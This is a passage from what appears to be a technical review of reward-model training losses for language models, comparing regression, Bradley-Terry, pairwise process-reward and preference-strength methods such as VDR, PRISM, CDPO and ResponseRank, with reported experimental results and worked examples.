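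In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They used scores from three existing reward models as the ratings. They trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, with the Llama model's internal representation of each response as the features. For each of the other 200 prompts, they then selected the response that each scorer scored highest.

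With 64 or more rated responses per training prompt, VDR had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 9.7% and 13.0% lower for two Skywork models and 24.0% lower for ArmoRM. Both methods used the same responses and ratings, so the gain comes from the form of the loss. But preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, and with so few, VDR had no consistent advantage. The result is more relevant to developers who can generate and score many responses automatically.

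The experiment doesn't show why VDR won, but a plausible reason is that the linear scorer could not represent some of the offsets. On one dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 81% of the variation in ArmoRM's combined score was between prompts, compared with 53% for the Skywork model based on Qwen3. If Lee and colleagues used the combined score, VR had the most irrelevant variation to fit in the case where it did worst.

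### Selecting from a pool

Prompt offsets matter again when a developer filters a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built their evaluation method, Poolwise, for this task. It measures the average rating of the selected responses and, separately, pair accuracy within prompts.

Their training experiment divides VR's loss into two parts. For n responses to one prompt, let eⱼ be the model's score for response j minus its rating, and let ē be the average of these errors. Then

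(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē².

The first term on the right, the within-prompt part, equals VDR's loss up to a constant factor, since the average squared difference between two errors is 2n/(n − 1) times this term. The second term, the prompt-mean part, is the squared difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. If a model scores d and e at 4 and 2 when their ratings are 6 and 5, the errors are −2 and −3. The within-prompt part is 0.25, the prompt-mean part is 6.25, and the total is 6.5.

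Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same starting model three times, with the same responses, training settings and number of updates. The first version used both parts of the loss with the correct mean ratings. The second also used both parts, but with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts. The third omitted the prompt-mean part, which makes it VDR. The first two versions differ only in which mean rating each prompt was given, so any difference in their results comes from the information in the means.

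The training data came from HelpSteer, whose annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers used 5,239 prompts with four responses each, trained every version with five random seeds, and tested on 1,123 other prompts. The last column of the table gives the average rating of the 30% of responses that each model scored highest.

| Model size | Prompt means in training | Pair accuracy | Rating of selected responses |
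|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the model trained without the means had the highest pair accuracy but selected worse responses than the model trained with the correct means. At the larger size, the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points lower on average (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Random selection would have averaged 2.850, and selection by the ratings themselves 3.808. The model with correct means achieved 52% of the possible improvement over random selection, and the model without them 39%. Permuted means didn't help, so the benefit came from the ratings' information about prompts and not from the extra term in the loss.

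### The Bradley-Terry baseline

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset that also has a rating for each response, and tested the models on 378 HelpSteer prompts. The results below are for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The rating-margin version works like Llama 2's loss, subtracting the gap between the two ratings from the margin.

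| Training loss | Pair accuracy | Rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, correct means | 68.1% | 3.222 |
| Squared error, permuted means | 66.4% | 3.144 |
| Squared error, means omitted | 65.0% | 3.162 |
| Bradley-Terry | 66.8% | 3.042 |
| Bradley-Terry with rating margin | 66.8% | 3.072 |

The selection made with correct means beat the Bradley-Terry selection by 0.180 points (95% interval 0.124 to 0.244). Within prompts, the two models were hard to distinguish. Their pair accuracy differed by 1.3 points, with an interval that included zero, and the interval for the difference in the quality of their best-of-four choices also included zero.

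Prompt means explain only part of the 0.180-point difference. The squared-error model without means also selected better responses than the Bradley-Terry model, although neither loss determines the prompt offset. The two models differed in other ways, including their training settings and the use of rating gaps instead of binary labels. The 0.060-point difference between using correct means and omitting them is a better estimate of what the means added here. This smaller benefit is unsurprising because HelpSteer2's average ratings hardly differ between prompts.

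### Offsets in existing reward models

Removing the offset from a trained reward model's scores tests how useful the offset is without retraining the model. For each HelpSteer prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated 12 reference responses with two small language models, averaged the reward model's scores for them, and subtracted that average from the scores of the four rated responses. This doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

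Subtracting the averages made the selected 30% worse for all six reward models in the main test. The drop was 0.333, 0.264 and 0.148 points for the three models trained on preference pairs, and between 0.066 and 0.150 for the three trained on ratings. For two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it was 0.098 and 0.215. The subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the responses that the six reward models had selected. The replacements had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they displaced.

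The selected responses also did worse on measures other than helpfulness ratings. On IFEval, where a program checks whether each response follows its instructions exactly, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. On a summarization test, the selected summaries covered less of the required content for five of the six models, though the drop was statistically clear for only four.

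The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the offset undetermined, so it is surprising that the models trained on pairs lost so much. Training with this loss can still produce an offset that correlates with human ratings, probably because a single network scores every response. If the network learns that factual errors lower a response's score within prompts, it will also give low scores to prompts whose responses all contain errors. On HelpSteer, the six models' average score for a prompt had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating.

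However, these offsets are far from accurate. Differences between prompts account for a larger share of the variation in reward models' scores than in human ratings. On HelpSteer, the share is 45% to 65% for the reward models and about 26% for the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, it is 34% to 64% for the six main models and close to zero for the human ratings.

This is a reason to be cautious about using the scores as absolute measures. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss as giving "absolute quality assessments" suitable for thresholds and filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether a threshold carries over to new data by choosing one that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. It kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.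 Some of the increase may be due to better responses in HelpSteer2 rather than to error.

Better selection has also not been shown to improve the models trained on the selected data. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train one model on responses filtered by the original scores and another on responses filtered after subtracting the averages. Judges preferred neither model, but they often changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

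### Matching the loss to the decision

The study by Lee and colleagues is compatible with the one by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. When all the candidates answer the same prompt, fitting b* doesn't help to compare them, and it can use up capacity that a limited model needs for the comparison. But b* is part of the reward that the developer wants to compare when the candidates answer different prompts.

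Omitting the means also seems to work better within prompts when each prompt has more responses. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, it raised pair accuracy by less than a point at both model sizes with four responses per prompt, but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for the larger model with two. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in other ways and the researchers had tuned the training settings for the version with correct means. Lee and colleagues likewise found that VDR consistently beat VR only with many responses per prompt, and their theory predicts that VR can do better when comparisons within prompts contain little information.

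On RewardBench, which compares responses only within prompts, the choice has made little difference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports 93.0% accuracy for its best regression model and 92.7% for a Bradley-Terry model that used preference strength. Starting the Bradley-Terry training from the regression model raised accuracy to 93.7%. The paper attributes this gain to complementary information in the ratings and the preferences, so the result does not show that combining the losses helps.

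A model can learn how prompts differ in average score and still choose poorly among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg tested a judge that tracked differences between prompts fairly well but chose the best of four responses only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The same judge did much better when asked to compare two responses directly than when it scored each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The share of the possible improvement over random selection that the judge's choices captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of the pairs were deliberately easy, which raised both figures. The gain came from asking a different question, not from a training loss, but as with VDR, the answers give no information about how prompts differ.

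A developer who needs a compromise can minimize a weighted sum of the two losses. In their simulation, Lee and colleagues minimized (1 − α) times VR's loss plus α times VDR's, and chose α by measuring VDR's loss on held-out prompts. Whenever the data contained both signs of the feature, the result was close to that of the better method. This way of choosing α suits decisions within a prompt. For filtering, validation would have to measure selection across prompts, because VDR's loss does not depend on the offsets.

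### Process rewards

The same choice arises for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. The problem and the steps written so far serve as the prompt. Pointwise training labels each step correct or incorrect and fits the labels with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Pairwise training compares a correct and an incorrect step that follow the same earlier steps.

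Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that pointwise training makes models score steps too high because most of the steps they train on are correct. In PRM800K, a common training set, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. They also object that cross-entropy keeps adjusting absolute scores when the steps are already in the right order. If a correct step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one 0.80, cross-entropy still pushes the wrong step strongly toward 0, while the pairwise loss only widens the gap between them.

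They further trained an existing 7-billion-parameter process reward model with each loss on the same steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning errors, the original model accepted 69.3% of incorrect steps. Pointwise training lowered this to 67.3% and pairwise training to 61.8%. Because the data were the same, the difference between the two trained models comes from the form of the loss.

The full method, PRISM, also adds harder comparisons and introduces them gradually. It takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step, because it comes too early. This adds data without new human labels. The table shows both kinds of error in a related set of runs.

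| Further training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Pointwise, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Agrawal and colleagues consider wrongly accepting a step worse than wrongly rejecting one. If a verifier can only accept or reject a solution, rejecting correct solutions only means the developer needs more samples, but accepting incorrect ones limits accuracy however many samples there are. Suppose 20% of solutions are correct and the verifier accepts all of them. If it also accepts 69% of the incorrect ones, a random pick from the accepted solutions is correct only 27% of the time. If it accepts 47% of the incorrect ones, the pick is correct 35% of the time.

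The acceptance rates are weak evidence that pairwise training recovers the reward better, because they depend on a fixed threshold and the pairwise loss does not determine where scores lie relative to it. A model that only lowered all its scores would also accept fewer incorrect steps and reject more correct ones. Comparing the two losses at thresholds that reject equally many correct steps would rule this out. Agrawal and colleagues show that PRISM does better than the original model across thresholds, but that comparison also includes the effect of the extra data. More direct evidence comes from their simulation with identical networks and data, in which pairwise training ordered closely matched steps more accurately.

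Results on a second benchmark, ProcessBench, were mixed. Its F1 score balances finding errors against accepting correct solutions. After three stages of PRISM training, F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

PRISM nevertheless improved the choice of final answers, by up to 33% when a model sampled many solutions and up to 22% when the scores guided the search step by step. These uses depend on more than the margins between steps with the same history. A guided search compares partial solutions whose earlier steps differ. Agrawal and colleagues also chose the final answer with the highest total score across all solutions that reached it, so adding a constant to every score could change which answer won. As with the reward models trained on pairs, the network seems to have learned a usable common scale even though its loss did not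 require one.

Other comparisons of process rewards do not settle which loss is better. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) considered both pointwise and pairwise losses and used a pointwise loss for its main results. Its labels were estimates of how often a solution succeeds from a given step, which contain more information than a correct-or-incorrect label. Lee and colleagues trained models on similar estimates, either directly or after converting them to preference pairs, and used the models to guide a search on 100 competition problems. With a linear scorer, training on pairs led to 16 correct answers, compared with 15 for training directly on the estimates. With a small neural network, the counts were 13 and 10. Each method had only one search run, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

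## Ranking the comparisons by strength of preference

Rating differences are only useful if annotators rate responses on a consistent scale. Annotators may find it easier to judge which of two preferences is stronger. A loss can then use this ranking, for example by requiring a larger reward margin for a over b than for b over c when the first preference is stronger. Ordinary preference labels don't include this ranking, so any improvement may come from the extra information or from the loss that uses it.

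### What the order of differences determines

Researchers call a judgment that one preference is stronger than another a second-order preference. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, worked out when such judgments are enough to measure utility, the economists' term for reward. Their eleven axioms require, among other things, that:

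- a person can rank any two alternatives, and any two differences between alternatives, without contradiction;
- adjacent differences add up consistently;
- every two alternatives have a third halfway between them;
- no difference is infinitely larger than another.

Under these axioms, some utility function reproduces both the order of the alternatives and the order of the differences between them. Any two such functions differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. The order of the differences therefore determines their relative sizes.

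The halfway axiom requires infinitely many alternatives, unless the person is indifferent between all of them. Suppes and Winet illustrate their method with six household appliances. They note that six items cannot satisfy the axioms, but that more would presumably come closer. In the running example, suppose a scores 1 and c scores 0. If the preference for a over b is stronger than the preference for b over c, then b must score below 0.5, but the comparison doesn't show that its true score is 1/3. Adding a response with a reward of 2 would create three equal gaps, and if the person judged them equal, b's score would have to be exactly 1/3.

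Second-order preferences can also link the scales of different prompts. The margins of b over c and d over e are both 1, so if an annotator judges the two preferences equally strong, a unit of reward is the same size for both prompts. Each prompt's offset remains undetermined because it cancels within each margin. Suppes and Winet need only one constant because the person in their theory can compare any two alternatives directly.

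They also suggest using payments to elicit the order. If someone would pay more to replace b with a than to replace c with b, the difference between a and b is larger than the difference between b and c. This requires only that people pay more for larger differences, not that the payments are proportional to them. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe Suppes's position as a major departure from the view that utility is only an order, though it still ties utility to choices.

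### Why order alone can select the wrong model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only ordinal labels can always select the best available language model. They assume that a developer's preferences over models are consistent enough to be represented by a sum of rewards across prompts.

Suppose only two models are available. The first answers the example's two prompts with a and e, for a total reward of 8. The second answers with b and d, for a total of 7, so the first is better. If d had a reward of 8 instead of 6, the second model would be better, with a total of 9. The ordinal labels are the same in both cases, since a beats b and d beats e. An algorithm that uses only those labels must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The general proof has the same form.

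The theorem assumes that only some models are available. If a model could give the best response to every prompt, the developer would need only the order of the responses. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training involves trade-offs between prompts. In one DPO run, 27% of the 100 validation examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem also assumes that labels contain no noise. Writing about choice in general, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* that a person with unlimited time to evaluate the options always chooses the best one, so choices reveal the order of preferences but not their intensity. With less time, the person makes mistakes, and how often depends on the differences in utility. Repeated noisy labels could therefore reveal the margins in the two-prompt example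 and identify the better model.

Whitfill and Slocum give two good reasons not to rely on error rates: most datasets have only one label per pair, and the error rate may not reflect how much a preference matters. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, but the second preference matters far more. Their third objection is weaker. They argue that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of preference strengths across the dataset, and they find a more peaked one. But the model only assumes logistic noise in the choices for each pair, so the margins of different pairs can have any distribution.

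Second-order labels would solve the two-prompt example, since they show that a beats b by more than d beats e. With more prompts, they may not be enough. If the first model gains 2 on one prompt and the second gains 0.9 on each of two others, the first is better. If the second gains 1.5 on each instead, the second is better, even though the order of the three gains is the same.

### Asking for the size of the difference

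Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labelers directly for the size of each difference. Five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other in more than 25,000 pairs. This took them roughly 6% to 10% longer per pair than choosing a winner. The payments were hypothetical, and treating them as reward differences requires utility to be proportional to money, which is a stronger assumption than Suppes and Winet needed.

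Their version of DPO, called CDPO, minimizes

(βh − w)²,

where βh is the implicit margin and w is the stated payment. If w were 1/2 for every pair, this would be the IPO loss, up to a constant factor. Training IPO on the winners alone would therefore have separated the effect of the squared loss from that of the payments, but they compared CDPO only with DPO.

In the first experiment, labelers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. CDPO favored a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the second, an existing reward model supplied the true rewards for UltraFeedback responses. CDPO received the exact reward margins, while DPO received only their signs. CDPO's mean reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and its advantage grew with the true margin.

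The results with human data were more modest:

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs in which the model favored the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Neither model did much better than chance on the unweighted test. The payments seem to have shifted training toward the pairs that labelers cared about most, without improving the overall ordering. CDPO's implicit margins also had a 56% lower squared error against held-out payments than DPO's. Part of this improvement may be due to units, because DPO was trained without information about the payments' scale.

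### How ResponseRank works

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of strengths, which it infers from information that accompanies the labels. It has five steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups, called strata, within which the signal of strength means roughly the same thing. For response times, a stratum might contain one annotator's comparisons, since some people are always faster than others.
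2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first.
3. Rank the comparisons in each stratum by strength, with the fastest answer first if response time is the signal.
4. Add an artificial item, called the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking, with a fixed score of 0.
5. Fit the rankings with a Plackett-Luce model, using each comparison's margin as its score.

The method splits large strata into smaller rankings and puts comparisons with equal strength in different ones.

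The anchor teaches the model which response won. Because every comparison ranks above an item with a score of 0, the loss favors positive margins, meaning higher scores for preferred responses. If a ranking contains only one comparison, with margin s, its probability is

e^s/(e^s + e^0) = σ(s).

This is the Bradley-Terry probability, so comparisons without a strength signal can join the same training run as rankings of one.

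Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the method with four comparisons whose margins are 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The probability of this ranking is the product of four choices:

- The first comparison comes ahead of the other three and the anchor with probability 5.47/13.30 = 0.412.
- The second comes next with probability 2.72/7.83 = 0.347.
- The third comes next with probability 2.46/5.11 = 0.481.
- The fourth comes ahead of the anchor with probability 1.65/2.65 = 0.622.

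The product is 0.043 and the loss is 3.15. If all the margins were zero, the probability would be 1/120, or 0.008. (The second and third comparisons both took 1.7 seconds, so their order is arbitrary. Swapping them would give 0.041.)

The next training step treats these comparisons very differently from the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each margin up or down:

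| Margin | ResponseRank | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | +0.59 | +0.15 |
| 1.0 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| 0.9 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 0.5 | −0.28 | +0.38 |

The Bradley-Terry loss increases the smallest margin the most because that prediction is the least certain. ResponseRank reduces that margin, even though the label is correct, because this preference is ranked weakest.

A single ranking still does not give the margins finite optimal values. Doubling all four margins raises the ranking's probability from 0.043 to 0.124, and larger margins in the same order raise it further. As with ordinary labels, the margins settle at finite values only if some of the data conflict.

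Those values need not be the true ones. Suppose labelers compare a with b and b with c many times, following the Bradley-Terry model, and a perfect signal always ranks the first comparison as stronger. With unlimited rankings of these two comparisons, ResponseRank's loss is lowest at margins of about 2.8 and 0.56, instead of the true margins of 2 and 1. This happens because, under the Plackett-Luce model, an order that never varies is evidence of a large difference in strength. With unlimited data, the plain Bradley-Terry loss would recover both margins exactly. The case for ResponseRank is therefore that it learns more from limited data. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise note that the two methods generally recover different rewards.

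### Tests with known rewards

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial items with known rewards and simulated response times. Each training set had at most 50 comparisons, divided among five strata whose response times were multiplied by different factors. The first dataset had no noise in choices or times. In the second, choices followed the Bradley-Terry model and times were noisy. In the third, a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, generated both. Each cell below gives the PDC, which measures how well the learned distances match the true ones, followed by pair accuracy. Both are averaged over 100 runs with the full training sets.

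| Method | No noise | Bradley-Terry choices | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.50, 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.56, 77.7% |
| ResponseRank without strata | 0.42, 73.3% | 0.38, 71.0% | 0.33, 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.27, 69.0% | 0.26, 67.3% | 0.23, 67.2% |
| Regression on response times | 0.23, 64.2% | 0.24, 64.8% | 0.37, 71.4% |

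ResponseRank had the best results on all three datasets and needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match the Bradley-Terry loss.

The shuffled-time control keeps the winners and the form of the loss but assigns each response time to a random comparison, which separates the effect of the information in the times from that of the loss. It did much worse than the Bradley-Terry loss, so the gain came from that information, and the form of the loss was harmful without it.

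Dividing the comparisons into strata also mattered. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the version without strata as slightly better than the Bradley-Terry baseline, but in their tables it scores clearly lower. When they removed the differences in speed between strata, this version did about as well as the full method, and regression on the response times had the highest PDC in the noise-free dataset, at 0.70. The regression used the size of each response time and the exact formula that had generated it. Using only the order of the times loses some information but is safer when nobody knows how response time depends on preference strength.

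The PDC results are good evidence that ResponseRank recovered distances better, but they probably overstate the improvement. ResponseRank also ranked more pairs correctly, which alone can raise the PDC, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not compare its scores with evenly spaced scores in the same order.

### Agreement, stated strength and response times

The evidence from human preferences is more mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. To imitate ordinary preference data, they used one randomly chosen annotator's label to decide the winner. They then tried three signals of strength:

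- **Agreement** combined all four judgments, giving a clear preference twice the weight of a slight one. Three clear preferences for one response and a slight preference for the other gave a strength of 0.625.
- **Stated strength** was the chosen annotator's own description of the preference as clear or slight.
- **Response time** was the total time that the annotator spent on the comparison.

A fourth version ranked random pairs of comparisons in random order. The table shows average results over 30 runs.

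| Training | Accuracy on MultiPref | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, three passes through the data | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| ResponseRank, random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| ResponseRank, response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 75.4% (half the data) | 55.6% |

Ranking the comparisons by agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points and matched the baseline with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking them by stated strength raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different stated strength, so they contributed only an ordinary Bradley-Terry term.

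Part of the benefit on MultiPref itself comes from regularization, which reduces overfitting. The random order raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the three-pass baseline, although it contained no information about strength. Stopping the Bradley-Terry training after two passes raised accuracy by more. On RewardBench 2, the random order lowered the score by 4.9 points, so regularization cannot explain the gain from agreement there.

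The 3-point gain apparently required both the three extra judgments in the agreement signal, which the baseline never saw, and a loss that used their order. As described earlier, the Bradley-Terry loss gained little when it used agreement scores as probabilities, though another way of converting agreement to probability might have worked better.

Ranking the comparisons by response time did no better than ordering them randomly. MultiPref's annotators also had to explain their preferences, so the recorded time included much more than the time spent choosing. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. The method may work better with times from a simple choice between two responses.

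Longer rankings made better use of agreement but were more sensitive to errors in the agreement scores. When the researchers shuffled half of the scores, longer rankings did worse than the Bradley-Terry baseline, while rankings of two comparisons were much less affected. When about 75% of the strength data were missing, the advantage on RewardBench 2 disappeared.

These experiments tested the order of responses, so they provide no direct evidence about distances on human data. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret the gains on RewardBench 2's Ties category as a sign of better calibration.

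ResponseRank was also tested on three simulated robots and a driving task, using the exact difference in total reward as the strength signal. Its reward models were more accurate in 15 of 16 settings, and the policies trained on them ended with a higher reward in 12. Each setting had only five runs, and many of the differences were within the confidence intervals. On the simulated swimmer without noise, for example, the final reward was 168 with ResponseRank and 21 with Bradley-Terry, but the interval for ResponseRank was plus or minus 202.

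### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators can also compare the strength of two preferences directly. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose a loss for such labels. If m_s is the margin of the stronger preference and m_w that of the weaker one, the loss is

−log σ(m_s − m_w),

but training treats m_w as a fixed number. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. In their version for DPO, they also keep m_w between zero and a fixed maximum because training was otherwise unstable.

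This loss only raises the stronger margin, and by less once that margin is well ahead, whereas ResponseRank can also push the weaker margin down. How often each preference appears as the stronger one therefore matters a great deal. Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways to choose comparisons. Iterative sampling uses every preference as the stronger one equally often, while random sampling draws two preferences at random, so strong preferences appear as the stronger one more often.

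They tested both with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, using differences between the dataset's scores to decide which preference was stronger. Iterative sampling gave the highest pair accuracy, about 8 percentage points above the best baseline. It also beat a version of DPO that used the exact score differences as margins, so this gain cannot come only from more information about preference strength.

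Random sampling gave the highest correlation between the implicit margins and the score differences. Iterative sampling did almost as well when the correlation used only the order of the margins, but much worse when it used their sizes. Random sampling did not predict preference labels best, and its higher correlation may come partly from training more often on strong preferences.

When a language model judged which preference was stronger, the researchers tested only random sampling, which is easier to annotate. It improved the quality of generated answers but not pair accuracy. They did not test whether people can make these judgments reliably.

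### Contrasting margins without strength labels

If a dataset contains only one label per pair, the labels don't show which margin should be larger. For example, swapping the margins of a over c and b over c wouldn't change the fit to the labels. A loss that contrasts the margins must get their order from another source.

Repeated labels or labels on similar pairs can supply this order, but the Bradley-Terry loss already uses both. A loss could instead rank comparisons by the model's current margins, but this would reinforce the model's errors as well as its correct predictions. A random order adds false information, which lowered the PDC in the artificial tests and the score on RewardBench 2.

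Some methods infer strength from a full ranking of responses. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds ranked lists from ordinary labels to obtain second-order information. If a beats b and b beats c, the gap between a and c must be the largest, but any model that ranks the three responses correctly already satisfies this. The list does not show whether the gap between a and b is larger than the one between b and c, and lists for different prompts do not show which prompt has the larger gaps. The lists may still help a network learn from limited data because they produce more training pairs.

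### Margin terms, weights and soft labels

Developers who have strength labels can also use them without comparing pairs with one another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists three common adjustments to the Bradley-Terry loss:

- **A margin term** is the Llama 2 adjustment described earlier, −log σ(d − m), where d is the learned margin and m the strength.
- **A scaled loss**, introduced in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplies the whole loss by the strength, giving −m log σ(d).
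- **Soft labels** replace the certain win with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" that multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, so it is a scaled loss despite its name.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the losses for slight preferences, with m = 1, and strong ones, with m = 3:

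| Learned margin | Strength | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.313 | 2.127 | 1.313 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.049 | 4.018 | 3.049 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

The margin loss is still 0.693 when the model has already learned a margin of 3 for a strong preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that such high losses can move a model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss puts more of its weight on strong preferences that the model gets badly wrong. It may also be less sensitive to labeling mistakes, which are more common among slight preferences.

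*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the scaled loss for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, citing the finding in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that it worked better than the plain and margin losses. All three losses used the same pairs, but only the scaled and margin losses used the strength labels, so only the comparison between those two isolates the effect of the loss's form.

Neither adjustment is designed to recover the true distances. Suppose many labelers compare b with c, whose true margin is 1, and the developer gives every label for this pair the same strength. The scaled loss is then lowest at a margin of 1, whatever that strength is. The margin loss is lowest at 1.65 if m is 1 and at 3.54 if m is 3, so its result depends heavily on the numbers the developer chooses.

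When strength varies from labeler to labeler, the scaled loss counts a strong preference as several votes. If the 731 people who prefer b have an average strength of 2 and the 269 who prefer c have an average strength of 1, the loss is lowest when the margin between b and c is log(1,462/269), or 1.69. With a single label per pair, neither loss has a minimum at a finite margin. Strong preferences still tend to get larger margins with the scaled loss, because they cause larger training steps.

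Soft labels give every pair a finite target margin. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a margin of 2.94, and 0.65 to a margin of 0.62. The developer chooses the probabilities, so the target margins match the true ones only if those probabilities are right.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that none of these adjustments comes from a model of how people assign strength labels. It recommends ordinal regression, in which each label, such as "slightly better" or "much better", corresponds to a range of values of a noisy margin. Training learns the boundaries between these ranges along with the rewards. Developers then don't need to decide how many units "much better" is worth, but they still have to assume a form for the noise and assume that the same boundaries apply across annotators and prompts.

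Another option is to use strength only to select the training pairs. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images for each prompt and scored them with ImageReward. DPO improved the image model fastest when they trained it on the pairs with the largest score gap and slowest with the smallest gap, while using all six pairs gave results in between. The loss was the same each time, so the faster improvement came from using the score gaps to select pairs. However, this selection could distort the recovered distances, as keeping only the first and last response of each ranking did in the earlier example, even with unlimited data.

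## Whether better recovery produces better policies

Developers usually learn a reward to train a policy on it, so errors in the reward matter only if they make the policy worse. A reward that ranks responses correctly is enough, under some assumptions, to improve on the reference model, but it is not enough to reach the best policy. Even so, in several experiments, a loss that cannot recover the size of reward differences produced a better policy than the Bradley-Terry loss or DPO, both of which can.

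### Why the right order improves a policy

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a learned reward rank-preserving if a response with a higher true reward always has a higher learned reward. They prove that the optimal policy for any such reward under a KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference model.

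The proof is short. Let w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the factor by which training changes a response's probability. The average of w over the reference model's responses is 1, so

average true reward under π − average true reward under π_ref = Cov(r, w),

where the covariance is also taken over the reference model's responses. For the optimal policy, w equals exp(r̂/β)/Z(x), which increases with the learned reward r̂. If r̂ and r have the same order, w and r rise together and the covariance is positive. The same argument covers DPO, whose implicit reward is β log w.

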